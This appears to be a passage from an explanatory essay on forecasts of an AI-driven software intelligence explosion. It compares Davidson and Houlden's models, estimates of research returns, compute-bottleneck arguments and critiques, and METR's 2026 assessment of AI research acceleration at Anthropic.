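The training run is 100 million times smaller than Davidson's best guess and each copy takes a tenth as much compute to run, so the number of copies falls by a factor of ten million. This comparison exaggerates the drop in training compute, because the newer figure counts physical FLOP while Davidson's counts FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency doubled every six months from 2020 to 2028, then 1e28 physical FLOP in 2028 would equal about 7e32 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is about 1,500 times less than Davidson's best guess. With the same conversion, each copy takes about 6,600 times as much compute to run as he assumed,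 rather than a tenth as much.

The number of copies depends only on how much compute training takes relative to running, so the change of units cannot explain the drop. In 2023 Davidson assumed that training AGI would take as much compute as running one copy for about 3 trillion years. The figure is about 300,000 years in the August calculation and about 110,000 years in the illustration with 15 trillion tokens. The 2023 assumption came from Bio Anchors, which allowed for long horizons. Language models learn something from every token of text, so training them takes far less compute relative to running them.

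Davidson warned in 2023 that if AGI took less than 1e28 FLOP to train, there might be too few copies to speed up research much. The August figure for training is also 1e28 FLOP, but Davidson's threshold assumed 2020 algorithms. By that measure, the August training run is tens of thousands of times above the threshold. A million copies would be a large workforce if each matched an expert. But if each needed a thousand seconds to do one second of an expert's work, they would equal only 1,000 experts, and Davidson's warning would apply.

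## How much faster research goes with more AI researchers

A large AI workforce could speed up AI research in two ways. The pace would jump when the AIs started work, by an amount that depends on how many there were. It might then keep rising, because better software lets the same chips run more researchers, or better ones, who improve the software further. The pace would keep rising if the workforce grew faster than improvements became harder to find.

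### The initial speed-up

Doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace of research, because they duplicate each other's work and some steps can't start until others finish. Economists represent this parallelisation penalty as

pace ∝ *N*^*λ*

where *N* is the number of researchers and *λ* is a number below one. Davidson's 2023 simulation used 0.7. In Forethought's August 2025 paper, he and his co-author Houlden use 0.6, so twice as many researchers make progress 1.5 times as fast, and 30 times as many make progress 7.7 times as fast. The penalty doesn't apply to researchers who think faster, since a single fast researcher has nobody to duplicate.

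Research also needs compute for experiments, which Davidson and Houlden hold fixed. They attribute half of software progress to researchers' work and half to experiments, which means taking the square root of the research work:

pace ∝ (thinking speed × *N*^0.6)^0.5

With ASARA's 30 AIs per human researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast, the extra speed multiplies the pace of research by 5.5 and the extra workers multiply it by 2.8, for a total of about 15. Running 900 AIs per human researcher at human speed would provide the same amount of thinking but multiply the pace by only 7.7.

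If thinking speed is fixed, running ten times as many copies only doubles the pace of research. Uncertainty about how many copies could run therefore affects estimates of research speed much less than estimates of workforce size.

The quality of researchers may matter more than their number. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson cites a survey in which two people who worked on AI 2027 asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if every employee were as good as the company's best instead of its median. The median guess was six times as fast. By the formula above, a company would need about 400 times as many median researchers to get the same speedup.

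Davidson and Houlden compare several estimates of the initial speed-up:

| Method | Speed-up in software progress |
|---|---|
| Five AI researchers estimate the total | 10 times |
| The same researchers estimate each source of the gain separately | 28 times |
| AI researchers estimate how much a smaller compute budget would slow them | 21 times |
| AI 2027 adds up specific gains | 5 times for AI that matches top programmers, 417 times for AI that matches the best researchers |
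| The formula above | 15 times |

The five researchers' direct estimates of the speedup in overall AI progress ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. Davidson and Houlden double this figure because they assume that only half of progress comes from software.

All of these numbers rest on judgement, since nobody has yet used such a workforce. Davidson and Houlden estimate a speed-up of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. Their median is below most of the estimates partly because weaker AI systems will probably find the easiest improvements before ASARA arrives.

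### Whether progress keeps accelerating

Eth and Davidson explain the feedback with a toy model. One AI writes one paper a month, and the first two papers contain enough new ideas to double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AIs. The pace of progress then depends on how many papers the next doubling needs. The table compares a case in which each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last with one in which it needs 1.5 times as many.

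| Doubling | AIs at work | Papers, if 3× each time | Months | Papers, if 1.5× each time | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

In the first case progress slows down, even though the workforce doubles each time. In the second it speeds up, and efficiency in the model would become infinite after eight months, though real software would run into some limit before then. Progress would stay at the same speed if the number of papers needed doubled each time, because that would exactly cancel the doubling in the number of AIs.

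Outside the toy model, Eth and Davidson measure the same thing with the returns to software research, *r*, which is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. A "doubling" of software means any improvement that helps research as much as running twice as many copies would, so making each copy more capable also counts. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. In the table, *r* is about 0.6 in the first case and about 1.7 in the second.

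Progress could be fast for a while even if *r* is below 1. If *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but software still improves about 30-fold within a year. Eth and Davidson think this is roughly comparable to the current yearly improvement from software and hardware together. If *r* is 3 and the first doubling again takes a month, each later doubling takes 37% less time than the one before, and the fifth takes under five days.

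Those figures leave out the parallelisation penalty. For a given *r*, the penalty makes the acceleration of progress much more gradual, but doesn't change whether it happens. Davidson and Houlden calculate that if *r* is 2.5, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With no penalty and no need for experiments, it would have to double fewer than two times.

### Estimating *r*

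Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how quickly algorithms have improved with how quickly the research effort has grown. The best data come from image recognition, where Epoch AI estimates that training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

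Eth and Davidson raise these figures to between 1 and 4, because the figures mostly leave out new capabilities and improvements made after training. But the data come from years when hardware was growing quickly, and some of the progress may have come from running more and larger experiments. They therefore lower the estimate to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware.

Davidson and Houlden make the adjustments one at a time:

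| Adjustment | *r* |
|---|---|
| Starting point: image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also allows more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after the main training run | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No larger hardware on which to find new easy improvements | 1.7 |
| Software gets closer to its limits by 2030 | 1.2 |

The upward adjustments nearly triple the starting figure, and the downward ones cut the result by more than two-thirds. Most of these adjustments are guesses, so a final value slightly above 1 is weak evidence that progress would accelerate. Davidson and Houlden allow for this with a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and spread the probability evenly across it on a logarithmic scale, which puts about 58% above 1. Their statement that progress will "probably (~60%)" accelerate follows from their choice of range.

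### Years of progress in one year

Davidson and Houlden then simulate what happens after ASARA, drawing each input at random from its range. They assume that software can improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before it reaches its limits, and that *r* falls steadily to zero along the way. They call the distance to the limits a "massive remaining uncertainty". The results are:

| Progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
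|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

Since they assume that half of recent progress came from hardware, three years of AI progress requires six years of software progress.

In the median case, most of the gain comes from the initial speed-up. An eightfold increase in the pace of software progress, if sustained, is already equivalent to four years of overall progress in one year. Acceleration adds little because *r* starts at 1.2 and drops below 1 once software has improved about 100-fold. Fitting ten years of overall progress into one usually requires a high *r* and software that is still far from its limits.

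In another version, AI speeds up research gradually over the five years before full automation. The chance of three years of progress in one barely changes, but the chance of ten years in one rises from 17% to 32%. The paper attributes the rise to this version's higher values of *r* and more distant limits, which it uses because it starts earlier.

### Whether experiments limit progress

The main objection to these results is that AI research depends on experiments, and experiments need chips. Once AI researchers have made the best possible use of a fixed number of chips, adding more researchers won't help. Epoch AI made this argument in a blog post, using a standard economic formula that Davidson restates as

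pace = (½*C*^*ρ* + ½*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

Here *C* is the compute for experiments and *L* is research labour, both relative to today. The parameter *ρ* measures how well one can replace the other. As *ρ* approaches zero, the formula becomes the square root that Davidson and Houlden use. If *ρ* is negative, adding labour alone cannot raise the pace of research above a fixed limit. Epoch AI used −0.4, based on American manufacturing. The table shows how many times faster research would go with today's compute, ignoring the parallelisation penalty.

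| Research labour | *ρ* = −0.4 | *ρ* = −0.2 | *ρ* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000 times | 5.5 | 20 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | Unlimited |

In his April 2025 reply, Davidson argues that manufacturing is a poor guide. Economists typically see the ratio of labour to capital change by about a factor of two, but an intelligence explosion would change it by orders of magnitude. They also study the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. Estimates over longer periods put *ρ* closer to zero, perhaps because firms reorganise to use whatever they have most of, and fast-thinking AIs might reorganise in days or weeks. Davidson also finds the low ceilings on research speed-ups implausible. Unlimited superintelligent researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and learn more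 from small ones, so he thinks they would probably speed up progress at least tenfold.

Davidson's most direct argument is that researchers need compute only to run experiments. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on systems of the same ability. A sceptic can answer that the important experiments are those nearly as large as the biggest training runs, which grow as software improves. Davidson replies that algorithmic progress didn't slow down over the past decade, even though the number of such experiments the world could run fell.

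Davidson concludes that *ρ* is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and that where it falls in this range matters little until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. The table suggests it matters sooner, because with a thousand times today's labour, research goes three times as fast at *ρ* = 0 as at −0.2. He estimates a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year, despite limited compute.

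Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well compute can replace labour, using data from AI companies instead of factories. They collected wages, staff numbers, chip prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave 27 yearly observations. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over this period. If companies responded by using much more compute per employee, that suggests compute can replace labour.

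The measure they estimate is the elasticity of substitution. Above 1, labour can make up for a shortage of compute, so an explosion is possible. Below 1, compute sets a ceiling, and in their model an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as software improves, which they consider fairly implausible. They obtained two very different results:

- When they measured raw research compute, the elasticity was 2.58, so labour and compute are good substitutes.
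- When they measured the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs, it was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The results differ because a unit of compute became cheaper, but the largest models grew so much that an experiment near their size became more expensive. The raw compute data are somewhat better. But adding the size of training runs to the analysis changed the result, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right measure.

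The data are too weak to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed every company used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, but Davidson's argument depends on that number having fallen.

A similar disagreement affects *r*. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates that allowing for limited compute cuts the returns to research about threefold, to below 1. Davidson and Houlden make a smaller adjustment for this, from 4 to 3. If they had used a threefold cut and kept their other adjustments, their median would be about 0.5 and progress would slow down. The piece calls for direct tests, such as randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets.

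### More copies or better copies

Treating any improvement as equivalent to some number of extra copies implies that enough mediocre researchers can replace an excellent one. Tadepalli (2026) rejects this in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. In his example, it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

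Tadepalli separates AI's efficiency, how much research it does per unit of compute on tasks it can already do, from its capability, the share of research tasks it can do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research, and if only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks. An explosion therefore needs both to improve quickly enough, and each has its own version of *r* that must exceed 1.

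For efficiency, he finds that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen only slightly faster than research staff have grown, which gives a value of 1.07. For capability, he uses the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by the time they take a skilled person. That length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people, which gives a value of 3.45.

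| | Central estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |

Both values exceed 1 in 49% of Davidson's simulations, though he says this is not the probability of an explosion. The value for efficiency is the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations. In his model, efficiency gains increase the number of AI researchers, as population growth increases the number of human ones, so slow growth in the number of copies is the more likely obstacle to an explosion. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which could be another obstacle.

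This is a problem for Davidson and Houlden's estimate, in which converting capability gains into equivalent copies doubles *r* from 1.4 to 2.8. They also calculate *r* from gains in running efficiency alone and get 1 to 2, which they take to suggest that progress could accelerate without capability gains. But that calculation omits the three downward adjustments in their main estimate, which would reduce *r* to between 0.3 and 0.6 if applied in the same proportions.

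Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, makes a related criticism of models that track only efficiency, including one that Davidson and colleagues published in 2026. In these models, the AIs become more numerous but no more intelligent, which Ord calls a "labour explosion". He regards such models as something of a lower bound, since AIs could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

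Ord also points out that these models treat improvement as continuous, although each round takes time. If designing and training a new system always takes at least two months, there can be at most six rounds a year. Progress could still be faster than exponential, but it couldn't approach infinity at a fixed date, as it does in the toy model. Eth and Davidson expect companies to use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. For example, a company could use a 30-fold gain to train a system three times as fast with ten times the effective compute. Ord thinks training time would eventually reach a minimum. Davidson and Houlden tested a version with retraining and found almost the same results, but they let training time keep shrinking as progress accelerated, so their test doesn't show what would happen if training time had a fixed minimum.

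### Evidence from Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), released in November, gave the first detailed outside evidence on how much AI speeds up a leading company's research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at the company reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers well-specified tasks. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

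On the main measure, a combined benchmark index, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before. Other analyses of the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from other developers gives 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

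The result supports the idea that AI labour can speed up research substantially, even before AI can do all of it. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, overall progress is about 1.8 times as fast as it would be without AI. Davidson and Houlden assume that half of progress comes from software, so software progress would have to be about 2.6 times as fast. Their range for full automation starts at 2, which now looks low, although METR's lower figure of 1.3 would imply only about 1.5.

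METR's estimate gives much less information about *r*, because an influx of AI labour can double the pace once even if *r* is below 1, and because Anthropic's hardware and staff were not fixed. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is some evidence against an early ceiling, but not against one that would appear only when hardware stopped growing.

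Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence within a year. The value of *r* is meant to indicate whether the acceleration compounds without more chips. Finding out would require measuring progress while holding the compute for experiments constant.
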